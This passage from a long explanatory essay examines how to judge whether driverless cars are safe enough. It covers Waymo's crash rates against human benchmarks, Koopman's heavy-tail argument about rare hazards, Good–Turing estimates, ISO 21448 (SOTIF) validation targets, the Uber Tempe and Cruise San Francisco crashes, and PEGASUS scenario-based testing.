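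The Denver newspaper Westword treats none of the three as Waymo's fault. The Texas injury lawyer Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, says more cautiously that nobody has proved what caused them. The count may have changed since August. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that a crash on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries.

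The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, so they are presumably two of the three crashes that Waymo counts as causing serious injury or death. That would leave only one in which somebody was badly hurt and survived, which looks low. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries before 2025, and Reyes counts four reports of serious injuries with hospital treatment between June 2025 and July 2026. Waymo uses a stricter definition, counting a crash only if the police report classes someone as killed or incapacitated, and it lists the outcome as unknown if it can't get the report. Adding all six to the two fatal crashes would raise the rate to about 0.03 per million miles, which is still only a seventh of the human benchmark, though it leaves out any non-fatal cases from early 2025.

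Waymo vehicles were in two fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The IIHS data include 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on similar roads, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but it is not quite significant at the 5% level, and the human rate is not weighted for where Waymo drives.

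*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a less favourable comparison by the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman. At the time, Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for each traffic death. These rates are not directly comparable, because Waymo's includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, while the human rate counts each death once, however many drivers were in the crash. Counted the same way as Waymo, the human drivers in the IIHS data were in a fatal crash every 45 million miles.

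Raifman and Waymo agree that the company has not driven far enough for a clear conclusion about deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in June 2026, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years, though its fleet is growing.

### What a lower average can hide

Koopman and Widen's objection to relying on averages applies even to reductions this large, because harm can move from one group to another and new dangers can appear. For example, a fleet could prevent ten deaths among drunk drivers but cause five among pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by five, but pedestrians would be worse off without having agreed to the exchange. Waymo's figures are evidence against that particular shift, since injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%.

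Driverless cars have also created new dangers. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. The robotaxi then drove 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped and stayed put. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that, after a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and move it out of the way of emergency crews. Such a delay can lead to a death that crash statistics don't include.

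Waymo responds that road safety is a public-health problem, so driverless cars and human drivers should be compared by total harm. By its figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. Keeping the cars off the road until they made no unfamiliar mistakes would have meant accepting those crashes. The company also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

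Total harm also depends on how much people travel, and cheap, comfortable robotaxis may lead them to travel more. Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but the correct test is how much human driving robotaxis replace. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 robotaxi miles produce the same number of injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles. Total crashes fall only if those 100 miles replace more than 18 miles of human driving. In California about half of Waymo's miles are empty, so more than about 36% of the miles passengers ride must replace travel by car. That seems likely in most American cities, but it could be untrue where most passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

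Total harm is the right measure of whether a fleet benefits the public, as long as it includes harm that crash reports omit. But it does not reveal specific faults, such as the one that made Waymo's cars repeatedly drive past stopped school buses and led to a recall in December 2025.

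## When most hazards are individually too rare to meet in testing

Once Waymo knew its cars were driving past stopped school buses, it could work on a fix. Koopman calls this approach "drive/fail/fix". Whether it can make a car safe depends on how many other faults remain and how often each one appears. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that a company could fix every fault it found in a billion miles of testing and still have a car almost as dangerous as before.

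### A short list and a long list

The argument is about surprises, which are encounters with unsafe scenarios that the developers have not identified. Its first premise is that there is no practical end to such scenarios. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, grant that testers can always find another type. The second premise is that each kind is very rare but all of them together are frequent enough to matter. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) puts this as a 90/10 rule, in which 10% of the kinds cause 90% of the problems. The other 90% of kinds cause the remaining 10%, which is still far too many problems for a car with no driver to correct it. The slides' arithmetic also depends on the unstated assumption that a fix removes only the kind of surprise that prompted it.

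Koopman compares two cars that each meet one surprise per million miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, and the second can meet 100,000. Each drives a billion test miles, and engineers then fix every kind it has met.

| | Short list (100 kinds) | Long list (100,000 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
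| Kinds met at least once | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | 0 | 990 |
| Surprise rate after the fixes | Zero, with luck | One per 1.01 million miles |

With the short list, each kind turns up about ten times, and the chance that even one of the hundred stays hidden is 0.5%. With the long list, the engineers fix almost ten times as many faults and the car hardly improves, because 99% of the kinds have yet to appear. In general, if kind i occurs λᵢ times per mile, the chance that t miles of testing miss it is e^(−λᵢt). The average surprise rate left after fixing everything found is therefore

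Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt)

To halve the rate with the long list, the company would have to drive 69 billion miles and fix every hazard it met. This would take more than 300 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

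This result requires a heavy tail, meaning that the kinds of surprise nobody has met add up to a large share of the total. An endless list of kinds is not enough. Suppose the most common kind accounts for half of all surprises, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on forever. A billion miles of testing and fixing would still cut the rate from one surprise per million miles to about one per 700 million.

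### Telling the lists apart

Koopman's two cars both meet about a thousand surprises in a billion miles, so a failure count can't distinguish them. Checking for repeated surprises can distinguish them in far fewer miles. After 30 surprises, or about 30 million miles, the chance of having met the same kind of surprise at least twice is 99% for the short-list car and 0.4% for the long-list car.

The Good–Turing estimate turns the pattern of repeats into a number. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to the statistician I. J. Good, whom *STADS* (2018) cites. If engineers have logged N surprises, and f₁ kinds appear in the log exactly once, then

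chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / N

Hsu's (2025) lecture note *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* interprets this as a leave-one-out test. The test removes each surprise from the log in turn and checks whether another of the same kind remains. If none does, the removed surprise would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. This happens only with kinds logged exactly once, so f₁/N is the share of surprises that would have been new.

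The estimate is almost certainly zero for the short list and 990/1,000, or 99%, for the long list. Multiplying it by the surprise rate gives the rate that would remain after engineers fixed everything in the log, which equals f₁ divided by the miles driven. For the long list, that is 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million. This matches Koopman's figure, but engineers can calculate it without knowing how many kinds exist.

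*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) also gives a formula for estimating how many kinds remain undiscovered, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. With 990 kinds seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is about 98,000, close to the true 99,005. But chance could easily have produced 3 or 8 kinds seen twice, which would have changed the estimate to about 163,000 or 61,000.

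Real cars probably have a mixture of common and rare faults. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion. Fixing everything met in the first billion miles would halve the surprise rate. Doing the same for the next billion would lower it by only 1%, though an engineer might expect it to halve again. Engineers could predict this slowdown from the log of the first billion miles, in which about 495 kinds would appear once and only two or three would appear twice.

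*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. Good–Turing achieves this accuracy for heavy tails but fails when frequencies fall as quickly as in the endless halving list, so it is most reliable when a great deal remains unseen. An estimate near zero is good news, but we can't tell from it whether the unseen kinds make up a thousandth of the surprise rate or a hundred-thousandth.

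### What the log has to get right

The estimate assumes that surprises arrive independently and that their frequencies stay the same. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list several things that can surprise many cars at once, including clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes. Suppose a log contains 500 surprises, each of a different kind, so the estimate is 100%. A power cut then freezes 500 cars, and the engineers log each frozen car as a separate surprise of the same new kind. The estimate drops to 50%, though they have learned of only one new hazard. They can avoid this error by logging the power cut once.

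Engineers also have to notice the surprises. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path and passes too close, the error may go unlogged unless somebody complains or reviews the video. Böhme makes the same point about software testing, where the statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of failure that the testing tools can recognise.

Sorting surprises into kinds is harder still, because the estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends Good–Turing to cover situations with too few examples as well as those with none. The paper tests the method on 1,533 five-second recordings from sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and sitting. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose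 each time. With still finer categories, about 95% of the expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take the agreement as evidence that the method is general. It may show only that both sets of categories were very fine for so little data.

For drive/fail/fix, engineers can usefully count surprises as the same kind if one fix removes them all. If they instead file every near miss with a pedestrian under "pedestrian", they will see many repeats and get a reassuringly low estimate, even if each near miss had a different cause and needs its own fix.

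### Watching how fast surprises arrive

Good–Turing suits a log that engineers collect before they change the software. If they fix each fault as soon as it appears, and the fixes work, no kind of fault appears twice and the estimate stays at 100%. They then have to track whether surprises become less frequent. With immediate fixes, the short-list car's surprise rate would fall by 63% over the first 100 million miles, and the long-list car's by 0.1%.

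In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)*, Koopman recommends tracking this rate. Engineers investigate each incident and count those that reveal a gap in the requirements or the ODD description, leaving out ordinary bugs, where they knew what the car should do but built it wrongly. They also have to investigate near misses and harmless odd behaviour, or the rate will fall merely because nobody is looking. A rising rate may mean that the software has got worse or that the world has changed.

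A long stretch of driving without a new edge case is weak evidence that none remain. *Coverage Driven Metrics* suggests that after perhaps a million such miles, more driving may not be worth the cost, though it warns that this doesn't mean the developers have found every edge case. If new edge cases appeared at an average rate of one per million miles, 37% of million-mile stretches would still contain none.

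Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend by fitting a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures, though Butler and Finelli found them to be no shortcut for aircraft software. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the failure rate falls exponentially, exactly as it does on average in Koopman's two cases if engineers fix every fault as soon as it appears. In the Musa–Okumoto model, early fixes reduce the failure rate more than later ones, so progress slows.

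Zhao and colleagues fitted several of these models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing. A disengagement is a switch from the software to the human test driver. After each one, the models predicted the distance to the next, and the researchers compared the prediction with the actual distance. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated at first, while Goel–Okumoto remained an optimistic outlier even after the researchers corrected the models for their past errors. A heavy tail would produce that pattern, because a model that assumes all faults are equally common overestimates how quickly fixing them improves reliability.

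Zhao and colleagues consider the models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough, because a bad fix does not affect the forecast until the next failure.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, looked for trends in California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. Cruise's rate per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%. Waymo's fell by 2% a month, but its counts varied more than chance would explain, and when the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. Waymo may have been working through a long list of rare faults or moved its cars to harder streets.

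Disengagements are also a poor measure of surprises. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates passive disengagements, where the car detects a problem, from active ones, where the driver takes over without the car having detected one. Active disengagements are closer to what Koopman wants to count, but none occurs when the driver also misses the danger.

### The curse of rarity

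The rarity of dangerous events makes a car harder to train as well as to test. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) distinguishes this problem from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed grow exponentially with the number of variables. Deep learning handles huge numbers of variables well in games such as Go, but almost none of the data from driving contain information about danger.

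At each step of training a neural network, the software computes a change to the network from each example and applies the average. Liu and Feng consider a case in which only a share ρ of the examples are safety-critical and the changes from ordinary driving average out to zero, so the ordinary examples add only noise. If their changes are typically as large as those from critical examples, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary changes set to zero. When one example in a million is critical, developers need at least a million times as many examples to get the same precision.

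Training on the critical examples alone would avoid this, but somebody has to identify them. Liu and Feng add that the network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. This makes Koopman's long list a bigger problem, because after a billion miles the developers would have only one recording each for 990 of the 995 kinds of hazard they had found. They could create simulated variations of each, but they would have to guess which details mattered.

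### Whether real cars face the long list

Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides, and more recently he has written only that the tail might be too heavy for training to overcome. He also argues that companies have in effect admitted defeat by relying on remote assistants. That is weak evidence of a heavy tail, since a company partway through fixing a short list of hazards would want assistants too. Outsiders can't calculate a Good–Turing estimate from Waymo's public tables, because the tables sort crashes by type of collision rather than by underlying fault.

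Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with a heavy tail of rare hazards. Many human crashes have ordinary causes such as speeding and inattention, so a car can be much safer than human drivers even if nearly all its remaining faults are one-offs. The heavy-tail argument concerns how far fixing faults can lower the surprise rate, but the starting rate may already be tolerable. A fleet with one surprise per million miles would match the human death rate if about one surprise in 80 killed somebody. In 2022 Liu and Feng judged driverless cars more than ten times less safe than human drivers, but they were comparing disengagements with crashes, and Waymo's record suggests that disengagements were a bad proxy for crashes.

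The unstated assumption that each fix removes only one kind of hazard matters more. Suppose the 100,000 kinds belong to families of 100, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. A billion miles would then reveal 63% of the families, and the surprise rate would fall to one per 2.7 million miles. With families of 1,000, there would be only 100 separate things to fix, making the long list equivalent to the short one. The number of separate things to fix therefore depends on how the car learns as well as on what happens on the road. Developers can check how much each fix removes by driving another billion miles after the fixes. They should meet about 990 surprises if each fix removed only one kind, and about 370 if each removed a family of 100.

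Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, and he suspects that bad behavior is harder to remove when a single network learns the whole driving task. Even with the short list, the car would meet a surprise every 10 million miles if one fix in ten failed.

A car that generalises well from its training would start with a shorter list of hazards, because many unfamiliar situations would never become dangerous. Human drivers usually cope with things they have never seen before, partly by noticing that something is wrong and slowing down. A car that did the same could reduce its risk without anyone identifying the hazards in advance. If it recognised nine surprises in ten and responded safely, its rate of dangerous surprises would fall tenfold. With the long list, drive/fail/fix would take 230 billion miles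 to achieve the same reduction.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* therefore calls for cars that can detect unexpected situations. Koopman's slides also propose a checker, a simple conventional program that intervenes when the main software is about to do something unsafe. But a checker needs information about the car's surroundings, and the slides show only question marks in place of a method for validating machine-learned perception.

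Recognising a surprise is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, especially when every part of the scene is familiar. One of Koopman's examples is a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. If the car classifies them as a fixed sign and a pedestrian, it will stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross and then drive on without asking for help, because it has detected nothing unfamiliar.

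## Known and unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448

A car may drive past a construction worker's stop sign even though its cameras work and its software does what the programmers wrote. ISO 26262 doesn't address this case because it covers only malfunctions. ISO 21448 does, as part of what it calls "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 21448 in 2016 and released the full standard in June 2022 (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). An earlier public specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), focused on driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, where a person can correct some of the system's mistakes. A draft of the full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*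 (2021), covers every level of automation from 1 to 5.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system that works as built. It may lie in the specification, if the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or left something out, or in performance, if a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough. It does no harm until some feature of a scenario, called a triggering condition, sets off hazardous behaviour.

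Putze and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck with plates of ice on it. The car can barely detect the ice, which is a performance insufficiency, so it doesn't leave extra distance. If the ice falls, the car swerves as its designers specified, but swerving may endanger someone in the next lane, which makes the specification insufficient too. The triggering condition is the ice on the truck for the performance insufficiency and the falling ice for the specification insufficiency. On a warm day, the same car would follow the truck safely despite both insufficiencies.

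ISO mentions a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors, and a skateboarder whom the software detects as a pedestrian but then discards for moving too fast to be one.

Putze and colleagues point out that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", though it uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency. They suggest defining it as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm. Harm here means injury to people, so a car that could only damage property would pose no risk in the standard's sense.

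### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) uses the newer labels, "hazardous" and "not hazardous". An unsafe scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when testers discover it, and then to Area 1 when engineers improve the software or stop the car from operating in those conditions. ISO makes no further use of Area 4, but nobody can tell whether an unknown scenario belongs in Area 3 or Area 4 until somebody tests it.

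The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small, and ISO suggests picturing each area's size as its share of scenarios. That can mislead when hazards have a heavy tail. In the earlier example of a car with 50 common faults and 50,000 rare ones, the first billion miles of testing and fixing would halve the rate of surprises but shrink Area 3 by only 1%. The important quantity is how often the car will meet the scenarios in Area 3, which ISO also mentions keeping low.

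### From a list of hazards to release

The process runs from clause 5 of the standard to clause 13. Automatic emergency braking, ISO's own example, shows how it works.

Engineers first describe the system (clause 5) and list its possible hazardous behaviours (clause 6). For example, the vehicle might brake hard when nothing is in the way, and the car behind could run into it. Engineers can dismiss a behaviour only if it would injure nobody or if the people involved could generally control it. For any other behaviour, they must set an acceptance criterion for how much of the resulting risk is reasonable.

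Putze and colleagues call this cruder than ISO 26262, which grades severity and controllability and also considers exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. ISO 21448 ignores exposure at this step, and they found no stated reason for the change. But the cruder method has an advantage for rare hazards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a car that wrongly concludes it is on a motorway and offers hands-off driving. A crash could cause severe injuries, though drivers could usually prevent it. Because the situation is uncommon, ISO 26262 puts it in the class that needs no special safety measures. ISO 21448 keeps it in the analysis because a hazard can't be excluded just for being rare.

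Next, engineers look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). For a radar-based braking system, ISO lists manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans, whose echoes can look like an obstacle. The engineers then change the design (clause 8) and plan the tests (clause 9). One possible design change is to limit how hard and how long the car brakes on its own.

Clause 10 covers known hazardous scenarios (area 2). In ISO's example, tests on a track, in simulation or on the road show that the car no longer brakes wrongly for any of the known objects except a moving can. The company accepts this because a can rarely rolls in front of a car. Area 2 therefore doesn't have to be empty when the car goes on sale.

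Clause 11 covers unknown hazardous scenarios. Its methods include long road tests, fleet trials, randomised inputs and simulation. In the braking example, the company drives a mix of roads and weather that represents its market. Clause 12 covers the release decision. The 2019 specification allows conditional acceptance even if testers have seen behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event, as long as the company can argue that the risk is not unreasonable. Clause 13, which the 2019 specification lacked, covers monitoring after release. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this includes checking whether the residual risk estimated at release was accurate.

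According to Putze and colleagues, clause 7 requires both a low average risk and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. ISO's earlier text gives the example of a structure that always makes the car brake excessively. Few of the country's cars may pass it, but someone who lives nearby may pass it every day. The requirement partly answers Koopman and Widen's objection that averages hide how harm is distributed, but only for scenarios the company knows about.

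In the 2019 specification, only the statements of objectives are binding, and a company can claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it has met them. Putze and colleagues find the same pattern in the 2022 standard. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require anyone to quantify risk, so a company could assess it entirely in words. This matters because, under German rules, compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

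### Turning a criterion into miles

The standard encourages numerical acceptance criteria and suggests several principles for choosing them. One is that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones, and another is that its benefits should outweigh the risks it adds. An acceptance criterion limits harm but doesn't specify how to test whether a system stays within that limit. A validation target turns the criterion into something testers can check, such as driving a set distance without a particular event.

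As an example with invented figures, suppose human drivers have one injury from a rear-end collision per 10 million miles, and a company decides that unintended braking may cause at most half as many. The acceptance criterion A is then one injury per 20 million miles. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive 60 million miles without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that it meets this criterion.

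Most unintended braking hurts nobody, so the company can count the braking itself. An annex to the standard divides the criterion by the probabilities of the steps between the behaviour and the harm:

tolerable rate of unintended braking = A / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

Suppose a vehicle is close behind in 25% of cases (p₁), its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those (p₂), and 20% of the collisions injure someone (p₃). Then one in 200 unintended brakings causes an injury, and the car is allowed one unintended braking per 100,000 miles. The validation target is three times that distance, or 300,000 miles without unintended braking. At an average of 30 mph, this takes 10,000 hours, which 20 test cars could drive in a few months.

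A lower confidence level can shorten the test further. At 63% confidence, a value ISO mentions, 100,000 miles would be enough. The 2019 specification calls only for industry-standard confidence levels.

The 200-fold reduction depends on the three probabilities, which the annex treats as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the car. A car that drives mostly on busy motorways will have another vehicle close behind it more often than one that drives mostly on quiet streets. If each probability were twice the annex's value, one in 25 unintended brakings would injure someone, and the test would have to cover 2.4 million miles.

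They also object that the annex considers one hazardous behaviour at a time, though several can cause the same harm. If ten behaviours could each lead to the same injuries and shared the allowance equally, each could occur only a tenth as often, and the distance would rise to 3 million miles. Third, they argue that each probability should account for all the earlier steps. For instance, collisions after a false alarm are likely to be more severe on a motorway than in a car park.

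Putze and colleagues' alternative adds up every known route to the harm:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B is the hazardous behaviour it causes, and E is the hazardous event that follows, such as braking with a car close behind. The sum covers every known combination of the three. This corrects the arithmetic but greatly increases the work, because each probability needs its own evidence or a reason why none is needed.

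### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the agency found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who do that.

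The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the NTSB found that it could not predict her path correctly as the classification changed (Streetsblog USA, 2019). With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely and avoid her (WUNC, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019).

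In ISO 21448's terms, a person crossing away from a crosswalk was the triggering condition. Leaving such people out of the design was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency.

Every driver has seen people cross in the middle of a block, and Uber's engineers surely had too, but they may not have known how their software would respond. If so, the scenario was in Area 3 for Uber only because nobody had asked that obvious question. The 2019 specification, published ten months after the crash, tells engineers to consider the expected behaviour of other road users when they look for triggers, and anyone who did so would probably have thought of this scenario.

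Other dangers were known in advance, so Uber didn't need millions of test miles to discover them. Uber's system disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the system was driving, and KQED reports an early NTSB finding that this was intentional. That left the human operator as the safeguard. Police concluded that the operator was watching a television programme, and ISO's specification lists inattention as an example of foreseeable misuse. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also points to lax corporate governance and limited public oversight.

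### San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash of October 2023 is a better example of an unknown unsafe scenario. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over.

Cruise's cars pulled over after some collisions as a safety measure. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the software chose whether to stay put or move out of traffic based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise had therefore recognised that pulling over was sometimes wrong, but the software could still make the wrong choice after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of the car.

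Each part of this scenario was familiar. Drivers hit pedestrians, one crash leads to another often enough for Waymo to count secondary crashes separately, and people get trapped under cars. Cruise presumably had not identified that its software would respond to the combination by driving off. ISO suggests considering theoretical combinations of already observed scenarios, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 conditions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

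Testing would probably not have found it soon either. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) reports that Cruise estimated a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles without a software update. A 10-million-mile test would have had a 63% chance of including such a crash if one happened every 10 million miles on average, and a 10% chance if one happened every 100 million. For a 95% chance, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles.

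If the estimate is right, the hazard was too large to ignore but small enough that a good average crash rate could have masked it. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. This hazard alone would have caused such crashes at between a twentieth and a half of that rate.

The crash moved the scenario into Area 2 for Cruise, which recalled the software on 950 cars. Other companies that followed the news also learned of the scenario, but they still had to find out how their own cars would respond, since the same scenario can be safe for one system and unsafe for another. The 2019 specification doesn't define whose knowledge makes a scenario "known". A company could reasonably treat any published scenario as known, and would then have to learn from its competitors' crashes.

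### Bounding risks that nobody has listed

The main criticism of the standard is that developers can't list unknown scenarios, and that statistics can only put an upper bound on how often these scenarios cause harm. Putze and colleagues' sum illustrates the first problem, because they derive it by assuming that harm arises only through combinations somebody has identified. A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the total, so the sum is an upper bound only if the list is complete.

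ISO 21448 aims to reduce the risk from Area 3 as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", but does not promise a complete list of unsafe scenarios. It relies partly on design, since a second, independent sensor may catch what the first one misses even if nobody predicted the mistake. It also relies on testing under conditions random enough to expose surprises, with a statistical target for when to stop.

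This reply is partly convincing. In the braking example, testers count every unintended braking, whatever the trigger. An unforeseen trigger, such as a shadow or a metal bridge, would end the test just as a drinks can would. The test therefore puts an upper bound on the combined rate of all triggers, including unknown ones, even if they form a heavy tail. But this works only if someone has already listed unintended braking as a hazardous behaviour. For Cruise, the corresponding behaviour was moving off with a person under the car, and a test could have counted it only if the developers had thought to look for it. Testers can avoid this gap by counting injuries instead, but they then lose the 200-fold saving.

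For driverless cars, the test distances needed soon become impractical. ISO acknowledges this for some systems in its specification, and suggests replacing some road miles with simulation and expert knowledge of similar systems. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing and found that all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace it. One method in the standard's annexes estimates separately how often a trigger occurs and how often the car then misbehaves. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95%. This can save much driving when the trigger is common, such as an object in the road, but it works only for triggers already identified. Another method tests redundant sensors separately, which is valid only if they share no weakness. Butler and Finelli found it unsafe to assume this of separately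 written programs.

That leaves companies without an agreed amount of testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of a related document, ISO/TS 5083, which suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as today's Level 2 systems. A human driver watches the road at Level 2, so the same mileage is much weaker evidence that a Level 3 car is safe when the person inside may be reading. ISO 21448 gives companies a disciplined way to look for hazards and a correct method for bounding the rate of behaviours they have listed. For rare, severe harm from behaviours they have not listed, companies have to judge what counts as "an acceptable level of effort" and defend that judgement.

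### Components that learn from data

Abbaspour and colleagues still used the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 in 2026, and ISO's regular five-year review of it is due in 2027. In 2024, ISO published a companion for machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 when a component that uses AI contributes to a safety risk.

Its main addition is that developers must link each safety requirement to requirements for the training data, and look for gaps in the data that could make the car unsafe. If a network must recognise pedestrians in rain, for example, developers have to specify how many rainy scenes it needs and check that the data contains them. This would have helped with the early system that missed people in yellow raincoats, but only if its developers had thought to include rain in the requirements.

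Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for the software that decides whether a car is on a motorway. It would be allowed at most one wrong answer per ten hours, and if its confidence fell below 80%, the car would have to alert the driver and begin slowing down within a tenth of a second. Their overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one wrong answer per ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so the rest of the system and the driver would have to deal safely with 999 of every 1,000 wrong answers. The confidence threshold would not catch mistakes the software makes with confidence of 80% or more.

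ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for monitoring during operation, and a company that modifies an AI system must have it approved again before putting it back into use.

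## Scenario-based testing and what coverage means

In scenario-based testing, engineers list situations that could be dangerous, such as another car swerving into the lane, and test the system in each one in simulation, on a test track or on the road. This lets them skip the routine driving that makes up most test miles and teaches them little.

The German project PEGASUS developed this approach for motorways between January 2016 and June 2019. It had 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen. BASt, the German highway research institute, puts its budget at 34.5 million euros. The partners worked on a Level 3 system that drives at up to 130 km/h. Steininger (2019) explains in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* why they did not rely on mileage. German motorways had one fatal crash per 614 million km, and it would take 6.14 billion km of driving to show with 95% confidence that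 a system halves this risk. By the rule of three, 3.7 billion km without a fatal crash would be enough. The larger figure presumably allows for a few crashes, since a system with half the human rate would have about five in 6.14 billion km.

### One cut-in at three levels

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines the three levels at which PEGASUS described scenarios. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable parameters, each with a range and sometimes the probability of each value. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and it is the only kind that engineers can run. It becomes a test case when they add criteria for passing and failing.

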